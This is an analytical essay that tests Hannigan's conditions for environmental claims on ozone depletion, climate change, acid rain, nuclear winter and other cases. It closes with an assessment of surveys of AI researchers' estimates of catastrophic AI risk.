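DuPont did not always oppose the claim that CFCs harm ozone. In 1972, before anyone had made that claim, it invited other manufacturers to study what happened to the gases after release, and the nineteen companies that joined eventually paid for at least $20 million of research. It then fought regulation for a decade while also looking for replacements. In 1986, when work on substitutes was going well, it supported an international freeze, which it described as a precaution.

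Sunstein admits that the reasons for this change remain unclear, but several are plausible. CFCs were not especially profitable, so the profits may not have justified the harm to DuPont's reputation from defending them. DuPont could also expect to do better than foreign rivals in selling replacements. A team of experts that the EPA assembled in 1987 estimated that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much to make as CFCs, which then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. Few customers would pay several times the price while CFCs were legal, so a ban would create the market for replacements, and that market would be larger if many countries adopted the ban.

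American producers also wanted their competitors to face equal rules. Since 1978 they had been unable to sell CFCs for most sprays at home, while European firms kept selling them, and Europe overtook the United States in CFC emissions. US companies complained that this was unfair. According to Grundmann, the US government and industry then tried to turn the early handicap into an advantage by getting everyone else to accept controls. DuPont warned that a treaty with few members would drive production to countries that had not signed. Some European officials suspected that American firms had already developed substitutes in secret.

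Britain had different interests and saw the same science differently. Its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest CFC producers, whose exports earned foreign currency. European spray makers insisted that they had no alternative to CFCs, even though the sprays they sold in America had been free of them since the US ban. Britain, France and Italy kept urging delay until shortly before the Montreal Protocol. By 1990 ICI saw a business opportunity in CFC substitutes, and the British government had changed sides.

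The incentive was also easier to create than it would be for most pollutants. Five companies in four countries dominated world production of CFCs, and all of them made other chemicals. Economic incentives score 2 in both 1977 and 1987, because SC Johnson and Gillette were already selling the alternative in 1977, and by 1987 DuPont had invested in substitutes and publicly supported controls. The potential profit was also a drawback for campaigners, because some sceptics alleged that the chemical companies had invented the ozone scare to sell new products as their old patents ran out.

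### Did costs and benefits decide the treaty?

Sunstein offers a broader economic explanation. He argues that the United States led on ozone and held back on climate because of what each treaty seemed likely to cost and bring to Americans. His figures for the two treaties, in billions of dollars, are these:

| | Montreal, all parties comply | Montreal, US acts alone | Kyoto, all parties comply | Kyoto, US acts alone |
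|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the US | 3,575 | 1,373 | 12 | 0 |
| Costs to the US | 21 | 21 | 325 | 325 |
| Net benefit | 3,554 | 1,352 | −313 | −325 |

Each dollar that Americans spent on the Montreal Protocol would return about $170 in benefits, and each dollar spent on Kyoto less than four cents. The Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars, but five years of inflation is trivial beside this gap. The benefits of the Montreal Protocol to the United States would have far exceeded its costs even if no other country had acted.

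Both halves of the table depend on debatable assumptions. The EPA, which produced the Montreal estimates, expected ozone loss to cause more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 if nobody acted. It used a low discount rate, the rate at which economists reduce the value of future benefits, so lives saved far in the future counted heavily. The Kyoto estimates come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, who put the cost to the United States at $91 billion if countries could freely trade emission permits and $852 billion if they could not. The benefits were tiny because the protocol exempted developing countries and would have reduced warming by only 0.03 °C by 2100. Without vouching for the numbers, Sunstein claims only that officials had a rough sense of the contrast between the two agreements and acted on it.

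He does have evidence that comparing costs and benefits mattered on ozone. In 1987 the EPA wanted strong controls and the White House budget office resisted them. Then the president's Council of Economic Advisers concluded that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the costs, even on industry's own estimates. A participant called the study a major break in the dispute.

Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, rejects the whole story, in response to a newspaper column in which Sunstein had called Reagan an "environmentalist hero". By his account, officials at the EPA, the State Department, NASA and the US weather and oceans agency NOAA, together with the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), pushed for controls while the White House resisted for years, and the treaty came about in spite of Reagan. He gives more weight to the American producers' wish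 for equal rules and to politics in Germany, where the Greens had entered parliament. He credits their success with ending Europe's resistance to a treaty.

The two accounts are closer than they look, and both men rely on the same book, *Ozone Diplomacy*, by the US negotiator Richard Benedick. The United States began asking for international controls in 1983, DuPont came round to supporting them in 1986, and the economists' study arrived only in 1987, so the study cannot have started the policy, although it may well have stopped the White House from severely weakening it. Sunstein himself quotes a historian's judgement that the most important factor behind the 50 per cent cut was a group of activist US officials who took an extreme negotiating position and kept to it, which supports Grundmann's account. Still, the treaty's low cost helps explain why so few people fought those officials to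 the end.

Sunstein's explanation has a similar weakness on Kyoto. Magraw worked on these matters in the US government from 1992 to 2001. In *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, he recalls no agreed cost-benefit analysis that strongly influenced climate policy. He blames a Congress hostile to regulation, bitter partisanship, and, after 2001, an administration with close ties to the oil industry. When a member of Magraw's staff asked President George W. Bush at a ceremony in 2001 why he would not sign the Kyoto Protocol, Bush reportedly said that it wouldn't be cool.

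The table belongs in the separate note on costs and should not raise the mark for economic incentives. Nobody earns money when a cancer death is prevented in 2100, and Hannigan's fifth condition requires a gain that somebody can see and will lobby for, as DuPont did.

### Climate change, 1986 to 1997

*The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026), part of a history published by the American Institute of Physics, reports that by the end of the 1970s most climate scientists expected the planet to warm, but thought the change would probably not become evident until around 2000. Few members of the public were interested in a date so far off. In 1986 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate hearing that people might feel significant warming within five to fifteen years. The hearing counts as minimal attention, but little coverage or concern followed.

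Two years later Hansen testified again, said he was 99 per cent certain that chance could not explain the decade's rising temperatures, and became famous. His statement was stronger, but Ungar (1992), in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, attributes most of the difference in response to the weather. The United States was in a severe drought in the summer of 1988, which caused a public scare. Ungar argues that audiences respond to environmental claims tied to dramatic real events, and lose interest as the events fade. Hansen was available to popularise the issue on both occasions, but the drama and the reporters came with the drought, which campaigners could not control.

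Institutional recognition came quickly. In 1988 WMO and UNEP founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, and that December the UN General Assembly called climate change a "common concern of mankind". More than 180 countries signed a framework convention on climate change at Rio in 1992. The United States was the first industrialised country to ratify it, after making sure it set no binding limits on emissions.

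UNEP sponsored both claims, and both score a 2 for sponsorship once the agency was fully engaged, but it helped them in different ways. On climate, the IPCC describes its work as relevant to policy but not prescriptive. On ozone, UNEP's director Mostafa Tolba set up expert panels in 1988 to guide the treaty's expansion, including one on technology. He welcomed specialists from industry and the armed forces, especially from organisations that had promised to give up the chemicals, so governments could learn which substitutes worked from people who were already using them.

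The Senate voted 95 to 0 in 1997 to ask President Clinton not to accept limits that would harm the US economy or that exempted developing countries. The Kyoto Protocol, finished that December, exempted developing countries and required rich countries to bring their combined emissions in 2008–2012 to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level. Clinton's government signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. Bush later cited the 95–0 vote as proof that senators opposed the protocol, but Magraw points out that they never had the chance to consider it.

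Opponents ran an organised campaign of counter-claims. Early Clinton administration estimates suggested that Kyoto would add $70 to $110 a year to an average family's energy bill. An industry-funded study put the cost at $2,700 a household, with the loss of 2.4 million jobs. Sunstein considers the industry figures "wildly inflated" but notes that they received a great deal of publicity. Other opponents attacked the science, and some, such as Lieberman in *Doomsday Déjà vu*, tried to discredit it by comparing it to the case against CFCs.

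Industry had used much the same methods on ozone, and according to Andersen and colleagues, some of the same people attacked the science of tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate. They achieved little on ozone. Andersen and colleagues credit trusted scientists who put difficult findings into language that companies and governments could use. Divisions within business probably mattered at least as much. By 1986 the largest producer of CFCs wanted controls, and users were beginning to follow. American companies as a whole, however, sharply opposed limits on greenhouse gases.

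### The marks side by side

| | Ozone, early 1977 | Ozone, early September 1987 | Climate, end of 1986 | Climate, early December 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific authority | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Popularisers | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Media attention | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Dramatisation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Economic incentives | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Institutional sponsor | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Highest level reached soon afterwards | Action | Action | Attention | Legitimacy |

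The media scores remain undecided, as they did for biodiversity, because none of these histories includes a twelve-month count of news stories. Everything they do report suggests heavy coverage of ozone on both dates and very little coverage of climate change in 1986.

Climate science gets a 1 for 1997 because specialists still openly disagreed about how far the planet would warm. A tester who raised it to 2 would have to consider doing the same for ozone in 1987. The atmospheric scientist Sean Davis, quoted in The Conversation's *Ozone hole is both environmental success story and global threat* (2018), said that scientists were less certain about CFCs when governments signed the Montreal Protocol than they now are about greenhouse gases. Incentives get a 0 for 1986 because the histories name no one who stood to gain from action and said so. By 1997 there were possible winners, but the clearest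 were Russia and Eastern Europe, which could expect to sell $112 billion of emission permits. In the United States, the gains from new energy technology were still speculative.

Economic incentives are the only condition whose marks match the outcomes. Both ozone campaigns had a 2 and ended in binding rules, while climate change had a 0 and later a 1, and did not. Scientific authority had the same mark throughout. By 1997 climate change matched or beat the 1977 ozone campaign on every marked condition except economic incentives, and still fell short of action. If a 1 counts as meeting a condition, climate change in 1997 met all five that could be marked. This does not refute Hannigan, who never said his conditions guarantee success, but it does limit how confidently we can predict action from good marks.

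Four rows are too few to settle the question, and the two problems differed in more than incentives. Replacing CFCs was cheap and barely affected daily life, while cutting carbon dioxide meant changing how people produced energy, travelled, farmed and heated their homes. Low costs fit the pattern as well as visible gains do, and we cannot separate their effects with only these two cases. Grundmann goes further and calls ozone depletion a "tame" problem, one with a recognisable solution, and climate change a "wicked" one that governments can only manage.

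### Why the public cared more about ozone

Climate change and ozone depletion have the same mark for dramatisation in their later columns because the rule measures only whether an image circulates. By 1997, reporters were using "the greenhouse effect" as a familiar phrase, along with pictures of chimneys and floods, so the mark for climate change is correct by the rule. The equal marks still seem wrong to anyone who remembers both problems, because the rule does not measure whether an image makes people feel they are in danger.

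Ungar addresses this difference in a later paper, *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000). It begins with the paradox that as specialists learn more, everyone else becomes ignorant of a larger share of what is known. People have little reason to learn science that they cannot use or talk about, so a technical danger has to connect with something they already understand. Ungar uses the term "bridging metaphor" for a familiar image from popular culture that makes this connection. For ozone depletion, the image was a shield against deadly rays with a hole in it, and anyone who had watched *Star Trek* or *Star Wars* already understood the danger to a ship whose shield fails.

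The hole also set off what Ungar calls a hot crisis, a period in which a danger feels immediate, concrete and relevant to daily life. People could buy sunscreen, stay out of the midday sun or choose a different deodorant, and they had fresh news about the hole to discuss. Susan Solomon, one of the scientists who studied the hole, gives a similar explanation in Science News' *Contrasting the concerns over climate and ozone loss*, saying people understood that losing ozone meant more skin cancer. A poll cited in a sceptical article, Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), found that 94 per cent of Americans had heard about the thinning layer.

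Global warming had no such advantages. Greenhouses are familiar but not frightening, and the comparison does not suggest that anything has broken. The drought of 1988 briefly made warming feel like a hot crisis, until the weather changed. After that, no single hot summer could prove that the climate was warming, and an ordinary summer seemed to be evidence against it.

This account explains public interest convincingly, but it explains less about what governments did. The American ban on CFC sprays came seven years before British scientists reported the hole in 1985. The British government knew about the hole after that and still opposed strong controls until Montreal. A hot crisis may mainly increase attention and legitimacy, which would fit the founding of the IPCC in the year of the drought. Ungar calls global warming a *relative* failure. It gained news coverage, a scientific panel and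 a UN convention, which is far more than most environmental claims get, but it led to much less action than ozone did. A tester who gives a 2 for dramatisation should therefore add a note on whether the image suggests a danger that is close at hand.

### Where the two problems stand in 2026

The ozone treaty grew much stronger after 1987. Governments agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs and set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. They later added other chemicals, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty. By 2017 they had ended 99 per cent of production of the substances it then controlled. UCAR's *Ozone past and future* describes a simulation of a world without these measures. In the simulation, two-thirds of the ozone present in 1980 disappears by 2065, and people in much of the United States could burn after five to seven minutes in the summer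 sun.

The size of the ozone hole still varies from year to year. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth smallest since 1992, according to Wang's *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效* (2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade and reached 10.5 million square miles (about 27 million square kilometres) on 18 September, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). NOAA (2026) attributes its size to the weather and considers the long-term recovery on track. On current policies, scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

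Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports new research suggesting that space debris and leaks of ozone-destroying chemicals used as industrial raw materials could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to ten years. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that WMO has also warned that the ozone monitoring network is shrinking. Hannigan wanted an institutional sponsor partly for continuity, and even a treaty that every country has ratified still needs funding for monitoring instruments.

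On climate, governments replaced Kyoto's approach with the Paris agreement of 2015, under which each country sets its own target and the others review it. The agreement sets no binding timetable for cutting carbon dioxide emissions. In January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from it.

Governments have accepted binding international cuts for one group of greenhouse gases through the ozone treaty. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs in some uses. They do almost no harm to ozone, but some of them trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment, which requires them to phase HFCs down. Andersen and colleagues say the amendment was based solely on the benefits to the climate. HFCs are a small family of industrial chemicals, and manufacturers already sell replacements for some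 of them. The Montreal Protocol also had expert panels, a fund and trade rules long before anyone proposed using it to protect the climate.

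## Trying the test on environmental claims that stalled

Ozone depletion, climate change and biodiversity loss all became famous, so Hannigan's list still needs testing on claims that stalled. The cases here are untreated sewage in Canada, bovine growth hormone, acid rain and nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would chill the planet after a nuclear war. By contrast, people acted at once on the scare over Alar on American apples, but the evidence later looked weaker.

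### Sewage and bovine growth hormone

The claim that raw sewage pollutes rivers and bays needed no new scientific theory in 1994. Hannigan says it drew little interest because Canadian cities discharged their sewage out of public view and editors did not find it newsworthy. In his chapter on the media, he explains that reporters fill much of their quota from scheduled events such as press conferences and trials, and that television prefers short clips of action to longer stories about underlying causes. Daily sewage discharge suits these habits less well than a tanker running aground, which gives reporters a date, a place and something to film.

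Hannigan also cites a list of conditions for an event to become an environmental issue. It must attract the media, involve some arm of government, demand an official decision and affect the personal interests of many citizens, and the public must not dismiss it as a freak occurrence. Sewage met several of these conditions, since cities run the pipes and people swim in the water, but there was no event. Campaigners tried to make the daily discharge seem like one by comparing it to thirty-two oil tankers, apparently without much success.

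Canada eventually set national standards for treating sewage in its Wastewater Systems Effluent Regulations of 2012, with deadlines decades away for some cities. The marks for 1994 therefore describe a stall at that time and don't reflect the claim's standing in 2012.

Bovine growth hormone was one of three case studies in the first edition of Hannigan's book, along with acid rain and biodiversity loss. Campaigners lacked a tie to social justice, which Hannigan thought a serious handicap, and they faced an industry with a rival message. Hannigan notes elsewhere that biotechnology companies tried to present their products as a modest, harmless advance that was good for the economy.

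Betts does not report how the hormone case measured up against Hannigan's six conditions, so there is too little information to score it fairly. The case still matters because Hannigan attributed its failure to a factor that is not one of the six.

### What happened to acid rain

Modern concern about acid rain began when a fisheries inspector in a remote part of Sweden telephoned the researcher Svante Odén to say that fish deaths seemed to be rising along with the acidity of lakes and rivers. Campaigners then persuaded people to see acid rain as a distinct problem and not just another kind of air pollution. In Germany, they had the powerful image of dying forests. According to Betts, Hannigan thought that acid rain held public attention for a while and then gave way to other issues.

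Part of the reason is that governments dealt with much of it. In the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, the US Congress set out to cut yearly emissions of sulphur dioxide, mostly from power stations, by ten million tons from the 1980 level. Companies could trade permits, so those that cut emissions cheaply could sell the permits they did not need. Campaigners had won much of what they wanted, and reporters had less conflict to write about.

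Other parts of the problem lost public attention without being solved. Lakes and soils recover from acid much more slowly than the air does, and Congress set no comparable cap on nitrogen oxides, which also make rain acidic. News coverage can fall in the same way whether a problem is solved or dropped, so a tester has to look at emissions and damage as well as newspapers to tell which happened.

### How nuclear winter became famous

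Nuclear winter is the closest of these cases to the AI catastrophe claim. Both concern a global disaster that has never happened, so scientists have to argue from models and partial analogies.

The idea grew out of research on smoke. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen had been sampling smoke from forest fires in Brazil, according to the American Institute of Physics. When he read a 1975 National Academy report on nuclear war, he worried that the scientists had focused on dust and neglected the smoke from burning cities and forests. Crutzen and John Birks published a paper on this smoke in 1982 but did not estimate how much it would cool the ground.

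Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three NASA scientists made that estimate in *Science* on 23 December 1983. They reasoned that fires would carry soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that normally washes it out. There it would spread around the world and block sunlight. In their baseline case, a 5,000-megaton war, land temperatures fell to about −20 °C after a month and stayed below average for 300 days. These figures come from *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory.

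Sagan, an astronomer, was one of the best-known scientists in America. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* reports that he announced the findings in the popular press in October, two months before the paper appeared, and quotes a warning from the time that human extinction "cannot be excluded". Sagan wrote about the danger in *Parade*, a mass-circulation magazine, and for policy makers in *Foreign Affairs*. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) credits Turco with the name, which lets anyone picture the danger without knowing what soot does in the stratosphere.

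The Federation of American Scientists recalls that nuclear winter drew headlines around the world, conferences and television specials. It gives Sagan much of the credit, but also points to the fear of nuclear war, which was already intense in the early 1980s. The claims-makers had not created that fear, but it gave people a reason to listen, much as the drought of 1988 did for global warming.

### Why nuclear winter did not change policy

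Nuclear winter easily gained attention. In September 1982, after Crutzen and Birks's paper appeared, Congress held a hearing on the effects of nuclear war, and Sagan and other scientists testified several times in 1984 and 1985. The issue also gained considerable legitimacy. Congress ordered the Defense Department to review the science and its policy implications, asked for the review again the next year, and required the government to hold talks with the Soviet Union about joint studies. The United Nations commissioned its own study and accepted it without dissent in 1988, according to The Scientist's *Nuclear Winter*.

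The theory of nuclear winter did not lead to action. In 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that the possible climate effects only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, which it said US policy already did. President Reagan cited nuclear winter in support of his planned missile defence system. Soviet officials used the theory to argue against American ideas of a limited nuclear war, but the political scientist Leon Goure told Congress that he saw no public sign that it had affected their own military doctrine. Scouras and colleagues observe that officials repeatedly used the theory to support what they already believed.

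Some scientists think nuclear winter theory had more influence than this. Robock and colleagues write that it helped to end the arms race of the 1980s. Scouras and colleagues find no definitive evidence that it had a significant effect on arms reductions. Their judgement is safer because so much else was changing between the superpowers in those years. For the purposes of the test, nuclear winter reached legitimacy but not action.

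The most prominent opponent was Edward Teller, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes Teller's long feud with Sagan, whom Teller called a "propagandizer". Teller said that too much was uncertain for anyone to know whether the climate would cool, but he did not directly deny that it might. Other critics pointed out that Turco, Sagan and their colleagues had used a one-dimensional model, which represents the atmosphere as a single column of air, and had no accurate way to calculate how much soot the rain would remove.

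These were fair objections to the first paper, and many later studies found milder effects, though most still found serious ones. Improved models in the early 1990s estimated average cooling over land at 10 to 20 °C, so there was still scientific support for a serious effect when interest collapsed.

Each side accused the other of being politically motivated. Sagan's critics saw him as an opponent of nuclear weapons looking for another argument against them, while Ross stresses that the weapons laboratories stood to benefit from military spending. Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, found signs of political interests both in the assumptions behind the models and in the criticisms of them. This helps explain why the dispute was so bitter, but scientists' motives are not evidence of how much soot would reach the stratosphere.

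There were no economic incentives to accept the claim. Sagan wanted the world's arsenals to shrink below a threshold he put somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads, and no industry stood to sell more as a result. The clearest potential winner was the Soviet Union, which in Washington was a reason to distrust the claim. Goure testified that Soviet sources drew only one policy lesson, that nuclear war had to be prevented and the United States should therefore accept all Soviet arms control proposals.

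The claim also lacked strong institutional sponsors. Much of the research money came from the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, so campaigners for smaller arsenals depended on science financed by the government that owned the weapons. None of these agencies took up the cause. The United Nations study gave the claim standing for a while, but there was no permanent body to keep working on it.

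Scouras and colleagues think interest faded mainly because the Cold War ended, but their own count of publications suggests that this is only part of the answer. Output had fallen to one or two studies and policy papers a year by 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. They also point out that the risk of nuclear war has since grown again without bringing back the hearings of the 1980s. They name other causes, including scientific uncertainty and the lack of any remedy that officials considered practical. Officials thought large cuts in warheads would weaken deterrence, the threat of retaliation that was supposed to prevent war.

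### The official reviews of 2025 and 2026

Research picked up again in 2007 with models of a war between India and Pakistan. Scientists found that even this much smaller war could cool the world by an average of 1.25 °C for years and reduce rainfall by 10 per cent. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, another US weapons laboratory, modelled a similar war and found no nuclear winter, because they calculated that much less soot would rise high enough to stay aloft. A team at Livermore then found a larger effect than Los Alamos had, but one that ended sooner than earlier studies had predicted.

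Congress asked for an official review, which the National Academies published in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee did no modelling of its own. It found important uncertainties at every step from the choice of targets to the effect on harvests, and warned that they accumulate. For example, researchers know much less about what would burn in a modern city than in a forest. Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than countries now have, and some assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, although about half is more likely. The committee proposed new scenarios with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead, and asked government agencies to organise systematic comparisons of the models.

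This does not refute nuclear winter. Ross, who is openly critical of the weapons laboratories, points out that the existing studies largely agree that the world would cool substantially if a large amount of soot reached the upper atmosphere. They disagree about how much would get there. Nuclear winter's mark for scientific authority is therefore still 1, as it was in the 1980s.

No official review has reached a new conclusion in 2026. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly set up a panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war and report in 2027, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. It will be the first such UN study since 1988. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against the panel, the United States abstained and China voted in favour, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of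 nuclear war*. At a consultation in New York on 30 April 2026, experts said that even a limited nuclear war could cause widespread food shortages, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026). They drew on existing research, and their statement was not a finding by the panel.

Scientists meanwhile continue to publish. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear winter* (2026) raises the awkward question of whether the newer work on limited wars might make the use of nuclear weapons more likely by describing wars too small to cause a lasting winter.

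### Alar and action on weak evidence

American apple growers sprayed Alar on their trees to make the fruit ripen together and stay on the branch. In February 1989 the television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a warning from the Natural Resources Defense Council that Alar could give children cancer. Shoppers stopped buying apples, and by June the manufacturer had agreed to stop selling Alar for use on food in the United States. A federal ban was already in preparation. Hannigan notes that the data behind the scare later proved less reliable than people had thought.

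He offers a clue to why it spread so fast when he compares environmental claims with consumer brands. An advertising agency had studied 30,000 consumers in 21 countries and concluded that a product sells when people find it distinctive, relevant, familiar and worthy of respect. A claim about the apples in their children's lunch boxes was highly relevant to parents. They could also protect themselves on their next trip to the shop, at almost no cost.

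Less reliable evidence does not mean that Alar was harmless. But as with CFC sprays, people acted long before scientists agreed.

### The marks, and three ways to stall

The marks below follow the same rules as those for ozone and climate, so media attention is marked open where no count of stories is available. The arena is Canada's federal government for sewage and the US federal government for the others.

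| | Sewage, 1994 | Acid rain, early 1990 | Nuclear winter, end of 1984 | Alar, March 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific authority | At least 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Popularisers | 1 | Open | 2 | 2 |
| Media attention | 0 | Open | Open | Open |
| Dramatisation | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Economic incentives | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Institutional sponsor | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest level reached soon afterwards | None | Action | Legitimacy | Action, in effect |

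The marks for incentives are the most debatable. Engineering firms would have gained from building sewage works, makers of pollution filters from the limits on sulphur, and some growers from selling apples without Alar. These cases get a 1 because such gains are easy to imagine, but it is harder to show that they drove the campaigns. Acid rain gets a 2 for its sponsor because Congress had funded a federal research programme on it since 1980.

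If a mark of 1 counts as meeting a condition, sewage lacked only media attention and nuclear winter lacked only economic incentives. Acid rain and Alar met every condition that could be marked, and both led to action. This supports Hannigan's list, though a tester who already knows the outcomes may have chosen marks to fit them. If only a 2 counts, the list fails, because acid rain and Alar led to action with several 1s.

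The cases also weaken the pattern from ozone and climate, where only claims with a 2 for incentives led to action. Acid rain and Alar led to action with a 1, though no claim marked so far has done so with a 0. Scientific authority does not separate the successes from the failures. Popularisers and dramatisation do little better, because nuclear winter failed despite having one of the most famous scientists in America and a memorable name. They probably explain how a claim gets attention better than how governments respond to it.

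The claims stalled for different reasons. Hardly anybody noticed Canada's sewage, although the facts were available. People had heard about nuclear winter and the unsolved parts of acid rain, but other concerns displaced them. The science behind the Alar claim weakened, but too late to stop the boycott. If the doubts had come first, the claim might well have stalled.

These differences affect what campaigners can do. An unnoticed claim may need only an event or a better story. A displaced claim can return when circumstances change, as nuclear winter has begun to do, and it is easier to revive if an organisation has kept the research going. A claim whose science has weakened needs new findings, and publicity does it little lasting good. A claim can stall for more than one of these reasons. Nuclear winter was mainly displaced, but doubts about the first models also gave officials a respectable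 reason to set it aside.

### Is social justice a seventh condition?

The contrast between bovine growth hormone and biodiversity loss is weak evidence for a new condition, and several other cases count against it. Americans gave up CFC sprays because they feared skin cancer and stopped buying apples because they feared for their children, and neither campaign depended on concern about justice for a disadvantaged group.

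A tie to justice can even hurt an environmental claim. Negotiators exempted developing countries from the Kyoto Protocol largely out of fairness, and US senators objected to that exemption. Hannigan himself observes that middle-class audiences have long shown little concern for poor Black and Hispanic communities in the American South that face serious threats from toxic pollution, though these communities' claims are entirely about justice. Such a tie probably brings in allies who would not otherwise care about the environment, but it is not necessary, and a tester should record it in a note beside the six marks.

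An acceptable remedy is a stronger candidate for an added condition. Just before his list, Hannigan mentions that some claims fail because the solution would require too great a sacrifice in the way people live, but he does not make an acceptable remedy one of his conditions. Manufacturers could replace CFCs, power stations could remove sulphur from their smoke and shoppers could buy other fruit. Officials saw no way to prevent nuclear winter without giving up weapons they believed kept the peace. However, a good remedy does little for a claim that nobody notices, as with sewage, which engineers had known how to treat for decades.

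Remedies and incentives tend to occur together, as they did with the substitutes for CFCs. Nuclear winter lacked both, so that case cannot show which mattered more.

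## Assessing the scientific authority behind AI risk

As with nuclear winter, nobody can observe an AI catastrophe before it happens, but a tester can still judge the science by asking who vouches for the claim, what has been measured, and who controls the measurements. The arena is again the US federal government, as of early December 2026. A score of 2 still requires agreement between independent groups and endorsement by a science academy.

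### What AI researchers expect

The most widely used figures are now three years old. They come from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, sent in October 2023 to about 20,000 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. About 15 per cent responded, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) analyses the 2,778 responses. One question asked how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it powerless in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who received this wording gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, so a minority must have given very high numbers. Grace and colleagues found that, across several wordings, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance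 to outcomes as bad as extinction.

The question does not quite match the claim being tested. Someone who expects a permanent AI-equipped dictatorship but few deaths could reasonably give a high number. The answers also don't separate misuse from loss of control.

Despite its low response rate, the survey can still show that the worry is not confined to a few campaigners. Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation thought the danger negligible, between 6 and 8 per cent of those invited, or more than a thousand researchers, would still have given it at least a one-in-ten chance.

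Some critics object to the questions themselves. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who read them and declined to take part because he thought many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had hardly ever thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. This is a good answer to the charge that worried people were drawn to the survey, but a weaker one to Dietterich's objection, because people who have never considered a question may pick 5 per cent simply to mean "unlikely".

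In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, rather than to estimate probabilities. The team, at University College London, emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers in a public archive, and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. Only about 3 per cent of respondents named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 per cent, followed by careless misuse and misinformation. Most respondents (87 per cent) thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

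The two teams have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they could foresee the future, and that a single probability hides how unsure those researchers are. AI Impacts criticises the London team's response rate, which it puts at 4 per cent and the London team puts at 7.6 per cent. Both figures are correct, but the higher one includes everyone who started the survey, while the lower one includes only the responses that the London team analysed.

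Their results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The 3 per cent figure is also narrow, because the coders counted worries about alignment and control (4 per cent) and human disempowerment (1 per cent) separately. Still, all three together come to less than 9 per cent, so catastrophe was not the chief worry of most researchers in 2024.

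Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, and there are signs of more unease since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems). This is an opinion about policy, and researchers might hold it because of lost jobs as well as extinction, so it cannot be used to update the 5 per cent figure. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a paper from November, still takes researchers' views from the 2023 survey and compares them with the answers of 241 language models. Those answers add nothing to the scientific authority of the claim, because the models were trained on what people had already written.

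### Which experts should count

Estimates of AI risk can vary widely depending on who is asked. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median answer of 50 per cent to nearly the same question AI Impacts had used. The organisers partly attributed this to self-selection, since people who attend such events tend to be interested already.

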